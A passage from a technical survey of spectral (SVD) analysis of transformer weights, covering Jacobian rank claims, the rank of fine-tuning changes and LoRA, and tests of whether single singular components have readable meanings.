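A further experiment supports the role of training. The Schur decomposition splits a matrix into its eigenvalues and a remainder that describes how its directions feed into one another. In Llama, deleting this remainder from every block raised the composed effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and replacing it with random numbers of the same total energy raised the rank to 216. The collapse thus depends on structure the model learned, not just on the eigenvalues or the size of the remainder.

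### Does this limit the number of features?

Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements don't establish their claim that the bottleneck "bounds from above how many independent features any single forward pass can propagate".

A matrix can transmit more dimensions than its effective rank. In the last row of the table, the effective rank is 1.00, but the output still determines both coordinates exactly. A direction with a relatively small singular value may still matter to the prediction, as the truncation experiments showed for weight matrices.

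A derivative also measures sensitivity to small changes, which is different from the information a layer passes on. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs that are each 1 or −1, and applies tanh(10x) to each. The outputs are almost exactly 1 or −1, so the layer preserves all 1,000 binary features. But the derivative at each of these inputs is below one ten-millionth. If the layer also copies one other number unchanged, its Jacobian has an effective rank of almost exactly 1, even though the layer transmits 1,001 features.

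The calculation also leaves out most of the forward pass. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each last-token vector through each block as if it were the only token in the text, so it could attend only to itself. In the actual model, attention also brings in information from every earlier token, and the product includes none of those paths.

Finally, the composed matrices appear to use Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 samples, as the Schur experiment explicitly does. Averaging can hide what a layer does to individual inputs. For the absolute-value layer, the Jacobians 1 and −1 average to zero, although the layer preserves the magnitude of every input. A product of averaged Jacobians also need not resemble the Jacobian of any single forward pass.

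The results still support a narrower conclusion about these averaged, single-token versions of the models. Small changes to an early vector affect the final vector mostly along a few directions, and training strengthens this concentration.

### Exact at one input

The ordinary Jacobian predicts changes in the output, but multiplying it by the input generally doesn't give the output itself. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs a matrix that gives the output when multiplied by the input. The method holds every attention weight, gate and normalisation factor at its value for one prompt. The remaining computation is linear, and its derivative, the "detached Jacobian", contains one matrix per token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and summing the results reproduces the model's final vector. Golden's later version, *Equivalent Linear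 Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports relative errors below 10⁻¹³.

The activation function x·sigmoid(x) shows the difference between the two Jacobians. At x = 2 it equals 1.762. Holding the sigmoid at its value there, 0.881, gives the detached map 0.881x, which reproduces this output. The ordinary derivative at x = 2 is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.762. However, the ordinary derivative better predicts how the output changes near x = 2. At x = 1.9 the function equals 1.653. Extrapolating from x = 2 with the ordinary derivative also gives 1.653, while the detached map gives 1.674.

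Golden acknowledges that the matrices change greatly a short distance from the input, because the model's function is highly curved. One has to recompute them for every prompt, which takes about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B with an eight-token prompt.

The singular values of the detached Jacobians fall steeply. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise the stable rank of the composed blocks in Llama 3.2 3B as about 1 to 3. It falls steadily with depth, though for single blocks it has a large peak near the end. Golden infers that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire computation.

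This doesn't follow from the spectrum, because the prompt's embeddings may lie mostly along weaker directions, as (1, −1) did in the two-by-two example. The direct test would be to truncate the detached Jacobians, apply them to the prompt's embeddings and compare the resulting predictions with the model's own.

Even a successful test on one prompt would prove little. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² has rank one and maps x exactly to y, so one component is always enough to reproduce one output. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it comes from the model's own weights and gates, but an exact match at a single input isn't enough to show that a low-rank map explains what the layer does.

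### Few per input and few over all inputs

Suppose an MLP layer has 1,000 ReLU neurons with perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions, and each input activates exactly one neuron. The Jacobian has rank one at every input, but the layer uses 1,000 directions across all inputs, and someone who wanted to understand it would have to study all of them. The count of one direction per input is correct, but it describes how sparse the layer's activity is rather than how simple the layer is.

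Conversely, if a layer's output depends on only five directions of its input, then no Jacobian of that layer can have a rank above five. This bound holds only if the five directions account for the whole output. A rank-one fit that reaches 90 percent of R² because of one outlier coordinate doesn't limit the rank of the Jacobians.

Golden's low ranks therefore each apply to a single input. Whipp's ranks of 1 to 380 cover all the sampled tokens, but describe only the layer's linear part, weighted towards high-variance coordinates. Pearce and colleagues' eigenvectors hold for all inputs, but each set is specific to one output feature.

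One can count the directions a layer uses across all inputs by averaging JᵀJ instead of J. The eigenvalues of this average measure how sensitive the layer is, on average, to each input direction, and Jacobians with opposite signs no longer cancel. For the absolute-value layer, the average of J is 0 but the average of JᵀJ is 1. For the layer with 1,000 neurons, each JᵀJ has rank one, but their average has rank 1,000 once the sample includes every kind of input. The same calculation on a trained model could give thousands of directions even if the Jacobian at every input had an effective rank of seven.

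## Counting the components in what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning usually involves far less data than a model's original training. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the change in each matrix,

ΔW = W_new − W_old,

which the SVD splits into spectral components like any other matrix. ΔW could have far fewer of them than the weights do. If a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has full rank and fine-tuning adds a single term suvᵀ, the new matrix still has at least 999 components, but ΔW has one. For an input x the matrix now outputs W_old x + s(v·x)u, so that one component describes everything the matrix does differently.

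The way training works gives some reason to expect this. Each token contributes a rank-one matrix, gxᵀ, to the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix, where x is the weight matrix's input and g is the gradient with respect to its output. If the new data repeatedly produce similar x and g vectors, a few components will dominate the sum of these matrices. But the resulting weight change will rarely have only a few nonzero components, because every token differs a little and AdamW's weight-by-weight scaling generally raises the rank.

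Comparing the singular values of the old and new weights reveals little, so one has to decompose the change itself, ΔW. *LoRA-One* (2025) reports that when the language model T5-base was fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the singular values of the change were far smaller than those of the original weights in every layer. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning mainly increased the largest singular values and left the others almost unchanged.

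A model's behaviour can change drastically even when the spectrum of its weights barely changes. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, added random matrices to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, each as large as the change that had turned this model into an assistant. The effective rank of the weights (on raw singular values) changed by only 0.5 percent, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. Adding matrices with the real change's exact singular values but random directions gave 5.8 percent accuracy, so the spectrum of ΔW doesn't determine its effect either.

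### What unrestricted fine-tuning produces

Altaf also fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples. The table gives averages over the attention and MLP matrices, as shares of the maximum rank.

| Measure | Change (ΔW) | Original weights | Random matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank, raw values | 82% | 85% | 93% |
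| 90% of the energy | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Participation ratio | 38% | 54% | 75% |
| Stable rank | 10% | 18% | 44% |

The weight change from fine-tuning has a few strong components and a long tail. The strongest component holds 4.2 percent of the energy on average, compared with 0.6 percent in a random matrix. But reaching 90 percent of the energy takes almost as large a share of the components as it does for the original weights. The change had the same kind of spectrum in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters.

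A low stable rank is also weak evidence that the model learned something simple. Training on Wikipedia articles or Python code gave about the same stable rank as training on instructions, and Wikipedia text with its words shuffled gave the lowest of all, 4 percent. Altaf found that the released base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B were unrelated, with a cosine similarity of zero between their weights. Yet their difference had almost the same stable rank as the real fine-tuning change, which Altaf measured from a different base checkpoint.

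Rounding can also inflate the counts, because most released models store weights as 16-bit numbers. In the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, only 3 percent of the components of ΔW were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

Truncating ΔW gives a more direct test. In Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf deleted the weakest 17 percent of ΔW's components, which held 1.1 percent of its energy, and saw no measurable effect on 300 GSM8K problems. Keeping only about the strongest eighth of the components lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. That drop may be a large part of what ΔW contributes to maths, since the base model gets 59.5 percent with a different prompt and the fine-tuned assistant gets 62 to 65 percent.

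### Fixing the rank in advance

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, restricts the change from the start. It replaces W with

W + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant that sets the scale. Training adjusts only A and B, so ΔW can never have more than r components. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged.

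LoRA often works about as well as full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the two on RoBERTa-base in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, rank-1 LoRA scored 86.8 percent and full fine-tuning scored 87.5 percent. Across six tasks, rank-1 LoRA scored 0.2 to 3.1 points lower than full fine-tuning.

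Yet the changes from full fine-tuning on MNLI had effective ranks above 400 (a random square matrix of this model's width, 768, has about 620). A rank-one change to each matrix can nearly suffice for a task even though unrestricted training makes a change of much higher rank, because the task leaves most of ΔW undetermined. Two changes have the same effect on a layer if they differ only along directions absent from the task's inputs, and ordinary training does little to favor the one with fewer components.

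### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning also affect the original components differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original. They called a vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every original vector was below a threshold. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions, at ranks as high as 256, while full fine-tuning produced almost none.

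If the original matrix is square and full-rank, its singular vectors already span the whole space, so an intruder is always a mixture of them, despite its name. An equal mixture of five original vectors has a similarity of 0.45 with each, and would count as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5. LoRA probably produces intruders because it has to fit the whole change into a few components, and these can become as strong as the original matrix's strongest components.

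In RoBERTa, models with more intruders had forgotten more of their original training, measured by their loss on the kind of text they were first trained on (correlation 0.97). To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths with rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30 percent of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1 percent. They conclude that the strength of intruders isn't essential to the task, but this depends on the rank. In RoBERTa with rank-one LoRA, reducing intruders to 10 percent of their strength lowered MNLI accuracy by 18.7 percent.

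LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even though it adds intruder dimensions. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on coding instructions scored 0.509 on general tests after LoRA with rank 64, and 0.414 after full fine-tuning. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one.

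### The rank needed for supervised and reinforcement learning

The rank r needed depends mainly on how much the model has to learn. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate separately for each condition.

In supervised learning, where the model imitates written answers, the rank needed to match full fine-tuning depended on how long the model trained. High ranks matched it on instruction and reasoning datasets. Lower ranks kept pace at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. Thinking Machines explain this as a limit on storage. Earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, and a typical dataset contains at most about one bit per token for the model to memorise. Rank-one LoRA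 on Llama-3.1-8B trains about 3 million parameters, which can store about 6 million bits. Memorising 60 million tokens would therefore take a rank of about 10. This rough estimate may be too high, because useful learning doesn't require perfect memorisation, or too low, because a model may learn inefficiently long before its storage is full.

In reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones, rank-one LoRA matched full fine-tuning for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems. Training Qwen3-8B on harder problems went almost identically at every rank tested. The reward supplies at most about one bit per answer, so roughly 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply at most about 320,000 bits. Rank-one LoRA has about ten times that many parameters.

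Rank one here means one component per matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has seven matrices in each of its 32 blocks, so the whole change has 224 components. The choice of matrices also matters, since LoRA with rank 256 on the attention matrices did worse than rank 128 on the MLP matrices, with about the same number of trained parameters. The storage argument is about parameters rather than directions, so it explains why a rank-one change has enough capacity but doesn't imply that full fine-tuning would produce one.

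### Reusing the original components

LoRA can add any direction. In May 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, tested a stricter limit, in which fine-tuning can only rescale and recombine components the model already has. They wrote each matrix as UΣVᵀ, with the singular vectors as the columns of U and V and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. They then trained

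U(Σ + A)Vᵀ,

with U, Σ and V fixed and A nonzero only in its top-left 300 by 300 block. They did this for the MLP matrices in the last two blocks of DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model of width 768.

On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, this gave an average score of 86.73, compared with 88.25 for full fine-tuning and 88.62 for one version of LoRA. Yu and colleagues call the result comparable to full fine-tuning, though it is 1.5 points lower. Achieving it required training only 0.36 million parameters, 0.2 percent of the model.

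They also report that the top 30 components hold 10 to 15 percent of the energy and the top 200 hold 30 to 40 percent, and infer that a minority of the energy matters most for new tasks. But they measured these shares in the last MLP layers of ConvNeXt models, which are convolutional image classifiers, so the figures don't describe the DeBERTa matrices in the GLUE test.

The GLUE result is also weaker evidence for "a few components" than it sounds. A has 90,000 trainable entries per matrix and can mix the 300 components freely, so ΔW can have rank 300. All 768 original components stay in place. On MNLI, it made only a modest difference whether the trained block of 200 components came from the top, middle or bottom of the spectrum, so the strongest components weren't special.

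Masking experiments by Yu and colleagues are more relevant to how many components a fine-tuned layer needs. On four GLUE tasks, performance fell quickly when they removed components from the top of the spectrum but changed little when they removed them from the bottom. On some tasks, they could remove more than 90 percent from the bottom with negligible effect. These tasks have only two or three possible answers, which probably makes performance easier to preserve than in general text prediction. The result conflicts with the sharp loss that Staats and colleagues saw in fine-tuned BERT, perhaps partly because Yu and colleagues report results for attention and MLP matrices separately instead of editing both together.

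As further evidence of reuse, Yu and colleagues show that the leading singular vectors barely rotate during fine-tuning. They attribute this mainly to the small size of the changes, and a small enough change in any direction leaves singular vectors with well-separated singular values nearly fixed. In a small image model, the vectors rotated much more when the labels were random, suggesting that the task matters too, though random labels may also have produced larger changes. A random ΔW of the same size as the real one would be a better control.

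### When the weak components of a change matter

Model merging combines several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights or adding up their changes. Some merging methods discard the weak components of each ΔW as noise. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues found in *Model soups need only one ingredient* (February 2026) that whether this is safe depends on the task.

They first used CLIP models fine-tuned on 20 fairly small image-classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or types of car. Keeping the strongest 5 percent of each change's components preserved the mean accuracy over the 20 tasks. They then truncated the changes in CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Even keeping 95 percent of the components lowered these models' accuracy, both on ImageNet and on five test sets with different kinds of images, such as sketches.

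The paper's main text describes this as 95 percent of the energy, but its appendix describes it as 95 percent of the singular values. These two thresholds can keep very different numbers of components. In the random-matrix baseline for square matrices, reaching 95 percent of the energy took only 61 percent of the components.

The difference between the two settings fits the storage argument, because ImageNet has many more categories and training images than a typical small task. But the ImageNet models were also tested on unfamiliar kinds of images, while each small-benchmark model was tested only on its own task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the tests. A mean over 20 tasks can also hide a large loss on one of them.

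Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore reweight the strong and weak components instead of deleting either group. For the checkpoint with the worst accuracy on the five shifted test sets, reweighting raised accuracy on those sets from 36.7 to 44.2 percent. Shrinking the whole change uniformly, by an amount tuned on the same test sets, raised it to 45.2 percent but gave lower accuracy on ImageNet (77.1 against 78.6 percent). Altaf found a similar effect in Qwen3-0.6B. Multiplying the whole change by an average of 0.75 raised GSM8K accuracy from 62.3 to 65.8 percent, while shrinking only the weaker components until the change had the same overall size gave 62.9 percent. Some of the benefit of spectral editing may come from making the change smaller, so experiments that edit ΔW need uniform shrinkage as a control.

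### What the change says about the layer

When fine-tuning makes a low-rank change, we can trace what it added to a few directions. Rank-one reinforcement learning adds one input direction and one output direction to each matrix, and the resulting 224 pairs are few enough to study individually. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) recommends also measuring the size of the change and whether the original weights' dominant directions survive, because counting directions doesn't measure either.

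The original weights are still as complicated as before. For example, the added component might detect that a prompt is a maths problem and write a direction that makes later layers work step by step. A complete description of that component would not explain how the model adds two numbers, because the weights that do the addition were there before fine-tuning and are not part of ΔW.

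## Testing whether single components have a readable meaning

A small number of components helps explain a layer only if people can understand them. Researchers usually first try to translate a component's direction into words.

### Reading a direction as a list of tokens

The unembedding matrix can compute token scores for any vector as long as the model's final one, including a singular vector:

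1. Pick a component and take the singular vector that lies in the residual stream. For W_out this is the output direction u, and for W_in it is the input direction v. QK and OV matrices have one on each side.
2. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix. Ignoring the final normalisation, each score measures how much the direction would raise that token if the layer wrote it straight into the final vector.
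3. Read the ten or twenty tokens with the highest scores, and also those with the lowest, because the sign of a component is arbitrary.
4. Run the model on ordinary text and record v·x for every token. Read the passages where it is most positive and most negative, and some from in between.

The first three steps use only the weights and show which words a component could promote. The last step shows when the component is active. A component is slightly active on nearly every token, so the passages where its activation is most extreme may not represent what it usually does.

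A component can also have a clear function even if its token list is unreadable. The inhibition heads described earlier send a signal about position, which no single word expresses. In an MLP, one side of each component is a mixture of neurons (3,072 in GPT-2 Small), so that side can't be read as a list of tokens.

### GPT-2 Medium in 2022

The method goes back to 2022, when Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI company Conjecture, applied it to the OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Medium. Other researchers had already read single neurons this way, but Millidge and Black found that most neurons gave unrelated words, while singular vectors gave more coherent lists. In one head of block 22, one component gave words about writing, two gave ways of recording things, and another gave Twitter and other social media. The components of many heads shared a theme, while those of an MLP matrix covered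 unrelated subjects.

The first component was usually an exception, matching only very common words, or very rare ones when its sign was reversed. Davis Brown reported something similar in the image classifier VGG-16, where the top direction tended to encode a fur or hair texture shared by many classes. An analysis that starts from the largest singular value therefore often begins with the component least likely to have a specific meaning.

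Millidge and Black judged about 70 to 80 percent of the top 50 components in the later blocks to be interpretable. They labelled 960 components of W_in by hand, 40 per block, which took about six hours. They counted a component as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its top tokens fitted one theme. Most components in the first five or so blocks did not meet this standard, and components of an MLP matrix usually had no readable meaning from about the hundredth onward.

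To cover more components, the researchers used GPT-3 to label the first 30 in each MLP matrix of three GPT-2 models, and used a second prompt to check each label. The share judged interpretable rose from about 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in late ones. But by GPT-3's labels, the first component was about as readable as the rest, which contradicts the hand labels.

The prompt may explain this. Its first worked example described a list of fifteen frequent words and punctuation marks as mostly prepositions, though only five of them are. This taught GPT-3 to accept the kind of list that the human judges had rejected. Millidge and Black warn that GPT-3 tended to invent meanings, and they checked its labels only by looking at known cases.

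Editing the components gives better evidence of what they mean. The words listed for one component of a head in block 22 were about fire. On a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", deleting this component lowered the word's log-probability much more than deleting the head's other components did. Deleting the component for ice raised the log-probability of "fire". However, a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many layers do similar work.

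They had much less success with QK matrices, which they attributed to these matrices often matching tokens by position or repetition, whatever the words are. Molina later read both sides of each component in GPT-2 Small and found partial exceptions. In the last block, the query sides of QK components had recognisable themes, such as punctuation or gender, but the key sides did not. Molina could interpret the OV matrices of nine of the twelve heads in the last block, one head in block 5 and none in block 0. One head in the last block mapped "Dairy" to "USDA" and "trading" to "Sales". These were one person's judgements, without a score or a control. The QK components of head 9.6 were labelled from activations instead, which suits matrices whose token lists are hard to read.

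### Components with nearly equal singular values

Suppose two components of a matrix have the same singular value, so that the matrix acts on the plane they span like the 2 by 2 identity matrix I. For any two perpendicular vectors a and b of length one in that plane,

I = aaᵀ + bbᵀ.

The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a valid decomposition, and so is the pair (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Nothing in the matrix determines which pair to use. If the first coordinate stands for law and the second for winter, the first pair gives one component for each subject, while the second gives one for "law and winter" and another for "law but not winter".

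Exact ties between singular values are unlikely in a trained model, but near ties cause almost as much trouble. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(1.01, 1) rotates its singular vectors by 32 degrees, while the same change to diag(2, 1) rotates them by 0.6 degrees. In a larger matrix, the plane spanned by two nearly tied components can be stable even when the components themselves are not.

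A reader raised this objection to Millidge and Black's results, pointing to a plot in which most of a head's singular values looked the same. They replied that the plot was misleading because it included the near-zero values beyond the head's width of 64, which flattened the rest of the curve. In a plot without those, the remaining values fell roughly exponentially, and Millidge and Black judged that none was close enough to its neighbours to cause the problem.

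Whether that is right depends on how noisy the weights are, and they gave no estimate. If 64 singular values fall from 10 to 0.6 by a constant ratio, each is about 4 percent smaller than the one before, and an off-diagonal disturbance of only 1 percent rotates two neighbours by about 12 degrees. The gaps can be far smaller in MLP matrices. In the random 768 by 3,072 matrix from earlier, neighbours differ by only about 0.1 percent. Labels for components in the bulk of such a spectrum are probably worthless, but labels for outliers are much safer.

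Nearly equal singular values also limit the theoretical case for reading meaning into single components. Franco and colleagues matched singular vectors to 20 pairs of features in a simulated head, but the training target gave each pair a different strength, from 26 down to 7. If the strengths had been equal, the SVD could not have separated the pairs. They also warn that in real models some singular vectors may follow directions that many features share.

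Millidge and Black conceded that a model might compute with a direction that mixes several components, and that reading the components one at a time can't rule this out.

### Lists that look meaningful anyway

People easily find themes in lists of words, and a label chosen after reading a list will usually fit it to some extent. As a control, Millidge and Black decomposed random matrices and found no themes, so the unembedding matrix doesn't turn every direction into a sensible list.

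That control doesn't show that the layer uses the theme. One reader compared the results with latent semantic analysis, an old search technique that takes the SVD of a table counting how often each word occurs in each document. Its directions are readable too, even though it involves no language model, because it groups words that occur in the same documents. The readable components of a trained matrix could likewise reflect which words occurred together in its training text. The reader acknowledged that such associations may be a large part of what the later layers process, in which case the lists would still be informative.

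A label can also describe a component's words correctly but misstate how the model uses them, as with the component of head 11.7 that promotes feminine pronouns regardless of the name. Another reader asked what would happen if one deleted every readable component, or every unreadable one, which would directly test how readability relates to behaviour. Millidge and Black had not tried this and suspected that deleting so much would severely disrupt the model.

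Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, offer a stricter test, although they applied it to neurons and not to spectral components. They start with a number that needs no judge, the kurtosis of a direction's token scores z:

average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A bell curve gives 3. If 20 of 50,000 tokens score ten standard deviations above an otherwise bell-shaped distribution, the result is about 6.5. Among neurons that earlier work had linked to one concept, the median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B.

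High kurtosis only means that a few tokens stand out. These can be "glitch tokens", which the model hardly saw in training, so Avrahamy and colleagues excluded them. They then searched for high-kurtosis directions close to each neuron's weights, and a language model described each direction from its top tokens and the texts that activated it. To test each description, a language model wrote 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that didn't. The description passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the texts that fitted.

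In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, 46 to 71 percent of the descriptions passed, compared with 33 to 49 percent of descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features and 17 to 25 percent of random descriptions. The same test would work for the input side of a spectral component, but it would need a random baseline because some descriptions pass by chance.

### Three studies from 2026

Three recent studies test components taken directly from the weights. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) treat each MLP component as a detector of an input pattern paired with an output direction. *From Weights to Concepts* describes the components of CLIP's attention heads in phrases. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) cut each matrix into strips before decomposing it.

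| Study | Model and matrices | Score | Baselines | Comparison with sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Andrzejak | GPT-2 family, MLP matrices | Contribution to a prediction | Methods that train a proxy model | On speed: orders of magnitude faster than trained proxies |
| *From Weights to Concepts* | CLIP ViT-L/14, OV matrices in the last four blocks | Match between description and vector, and coherence rated 1 to 5 by GPT-5-mini | Simpler ways to choose phrases, labels for whole heads, random deletions | On training and data needs, not on scores |
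| Manvi and Tajreen | Gemma 2 2B, seven matrices in each of 26 blocks | Share of output energy, and effect of adding a direction | Ordinary SVD, strongest columns, random directions | None |

None of the three comparisons tests whether people find spectral components more readable than autoencoder features.

Xue and Andrzejak's score measures influence, ranking components by their contribution to a chosen token. A few of the top-ranked components can recover the prediction, according to *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which also describes the ranking. This kind of selection needs a control. If 50 components each raise a token's score by 1 and 50 others each lower it by 1, the layer has no net effect on that score, but keeping only the ten top-ranked components would raise it by 10. Repeating the selection for a wrong token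 would show how easily a few components can produce any answer.

Yan and colleagues object instead that every spectral component still connects to almost every input and output coordinate. They split each matrix into two sparse factors, and needed fewer connections than trained replacements to reproduce the same task behaviour. Having fewer connections makes the diagram smaller but not necessarily easier to read, because single coordinates of the residual stream often have no clear meaning either.

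Components are easier to test for meaning in CLIP than in a language model because CLIP's text encoder places any phrase in the same space as its images. *From Weights to Concepts* writes each component's output direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases from a dictionary. The phrases for one component in the last block were "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Those for another component, three blocks earlier, were "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so it seems to represent pairs.

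Listing the phrases most similar to a vector gave coherent descriptions, but they matched the vector poorly. A standard sparse-coding method matched it well but mixed unrelated phrases. The study's own algorithm did reasonably well on both coherence and match, but it chooses phrases partly because they resemble one another, which accounts for some of its coherence rating. Running it on random vectors would show how much of the rating comes from this selection.

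The deletion test is more convincing. The study deleted the components whose descriptions concerned backgrounds and tested the model on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 73.5 to 82.7 percent overall, and from 47.9 to 70.6 percent on the hardest group. Deleting the same number of random components instead lowered accuracy to 72.0 percent overall and 45.1 percent on the hardest group. A language model chose the components from their descriptions alone, so the descriptions must contain information about what the components do.

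Other edits helped less. Suppressing components linked to nudity and violence raised the rate at which unsafe images retrieved the matching safe caption from 38.9 to 40.4 percent. A CLIP model trained for this purpose reached 62.3 percent. Rescaling components to suit a task raised accuracy on three image sets by at most one percentage point.

Manvi and Tajreen say that their energy score doesn't measure human meaning. By default, they divide a matrix's input columns into strips of 512, decompose each strip and keep two components from each, which gives 36 for the MLP output matrix. In block 12, the directions of these components each held an average of 12.2 percentage points more of the layer's output energy than random directions, compared with 1.5 points more for ordinary SVD components.

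This comparison is unfair to ordinary SVD. The output directions of the 36 ordinary components are perpendicular, so their energy shares add up to at most 100 percent, and the average share is at most 2.8 percent. Directions from different strips can overlap, so their average can count the same energy several times. A fair comparison would measure how much of the output each set of components reconstructs as a whole.

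In their most useful experiment, they tested the token readout itself by adding single directions to the residual stream and comparing the resulting changes in token scores with those the unembedding matrix predicts. For MLP directions, the rank correlation was about 0.91 in the last block, 0.35 to 0.69 in the seven blocks before it, and between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six. In those early blocks, a direction's token list is almost useless for predicting its effect on the output, because later layers transform what the early ones add. Some of the early GPT-2 components that seem unreadable may therefore have meanings that token lists don't show.

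All 182 matrices passed Manvi and Tajreen's criteria, but these were lenient. For the effect of adding a direction, a correlation of 0.05 was enough, or about two shared tokens among the top 20. Only matrices that write to the residual stream from the seventh block on had to meet this standard.

### Checks before naming a component

1. Compare the gap between the component's singular value and its neighbours with the likely noise in the weights. For a small disturbance, the rotation in radians is roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the gap. If the gap is too small, label the subspace that the neighbouring components span together.
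2. See whether the component comes back. For a data-weighted decomposition, recompute it on different text. For plain weights, use a nearby checkpoint or, better, a model trained from a new random seed. Different seeds give unrelated coordinates, so compare token lists or activity on the same text, not the vectors themselves.
3. Mix in controls before anyone judges the lists. Include random directions and random rotations of the matrix's own components, and don't tell the judge which is which. If the rotated components seem just as meaningful, the meaning belongs to the subspace and not to the individual components.
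4. Predict the effect of deletion in advance, including which tokens should lose probability, on which prompts, and what should stay the same. Then delete the component, and for comparison delete others that write about as much. Measure log-probabilities as well as final answers, because other layers may supply enough of the same information to keep the answer unchanged.

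## What it would mean for a few components to be enough

"Five components are enough for this layer" could be a claim about any of four things:

1. The matrix: the five components add up to nearly the same matrix.
2. The outputs: on real inputs, the five produce nearly the same outputs as the full layer.
3. The behaviour: with only these five in place, the model's predictions stay within a stated tolerance.
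4. The mechanism: someone who understands the five knows how the layer does its job, and can predict what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

If a matrix rebuilt from its components exactly matches the original, it gives the same outputs and therefore the same predictions. If the match is only approximate, similar matrices can give different outputs, and similar outputs can lead to different predictions. Even an exact match doesn't explain how the layer works, since keeping all 768 components of a matrix always produces one.

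### Small cases where one claim holds and the next fails

A low-rank approximation can be close to a matrix and still reproduce its outputs poorly. In the diag(10, 1) example from the section on weighting, the first component had 99 percent of the matrix's energy but produced about 1 percent of the output variance.

A few components can also match a layer's outputs closely and still get the model's behaviour wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and its last layer adds a + b to the first token's score and a − b to the second's. Across inputs, a has a variance of 99, while b is 1 or −1 equally often. The component for a accounts for 99 percent of the output variance. But softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, 2b, so a has no effect on the prediction (ignoring the final normalisation). When b is 1, the full layer gives the first token a probability of 88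 percent. Keeping only the component for a gives 50 percent on every input, while keeping only the component for b gives exactly the right probabilities despite losing 99 percent of the variance. The same happens in a middle layer if the later layers' matrices map a high-variance direction to zero.

Reproducing a layer's behaviour doesn't establish its mechanism either. Suppose a layer with the matrix diag(3, 1) helps choose between "are" and "is". The first input coordinate is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and the second is the same for the noun nearest the verb. Both output coordinates are added to the score of "are" relative to "is". In test sentences like "The keys are", the subject is also the nearest noun, so either component alone picks the right verb. Someone who kept only the weaker component would conclude that the layer uses the number of the nearest noun.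 But after "The keys to the cabinet", the full layer gives 3 − 1 = 2 and picks "are", while the weaker component alone gives −1 and picks "is".

In this last case two sets with nothing in common both passed the test, and they passed only because of the sentences used.

### Necessity and rival sets

A set of components is necessary if removing it, while keeping everything else, breaks the behaviour. Researchers who study circuits, the subsets of a model's parts that carry out a task, usually test both removing the circuit and removing everything else. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) summarises the standard terms for these tests. A circuit is faithful if removing everything else preserves performance, and complete if removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every part under consideration.

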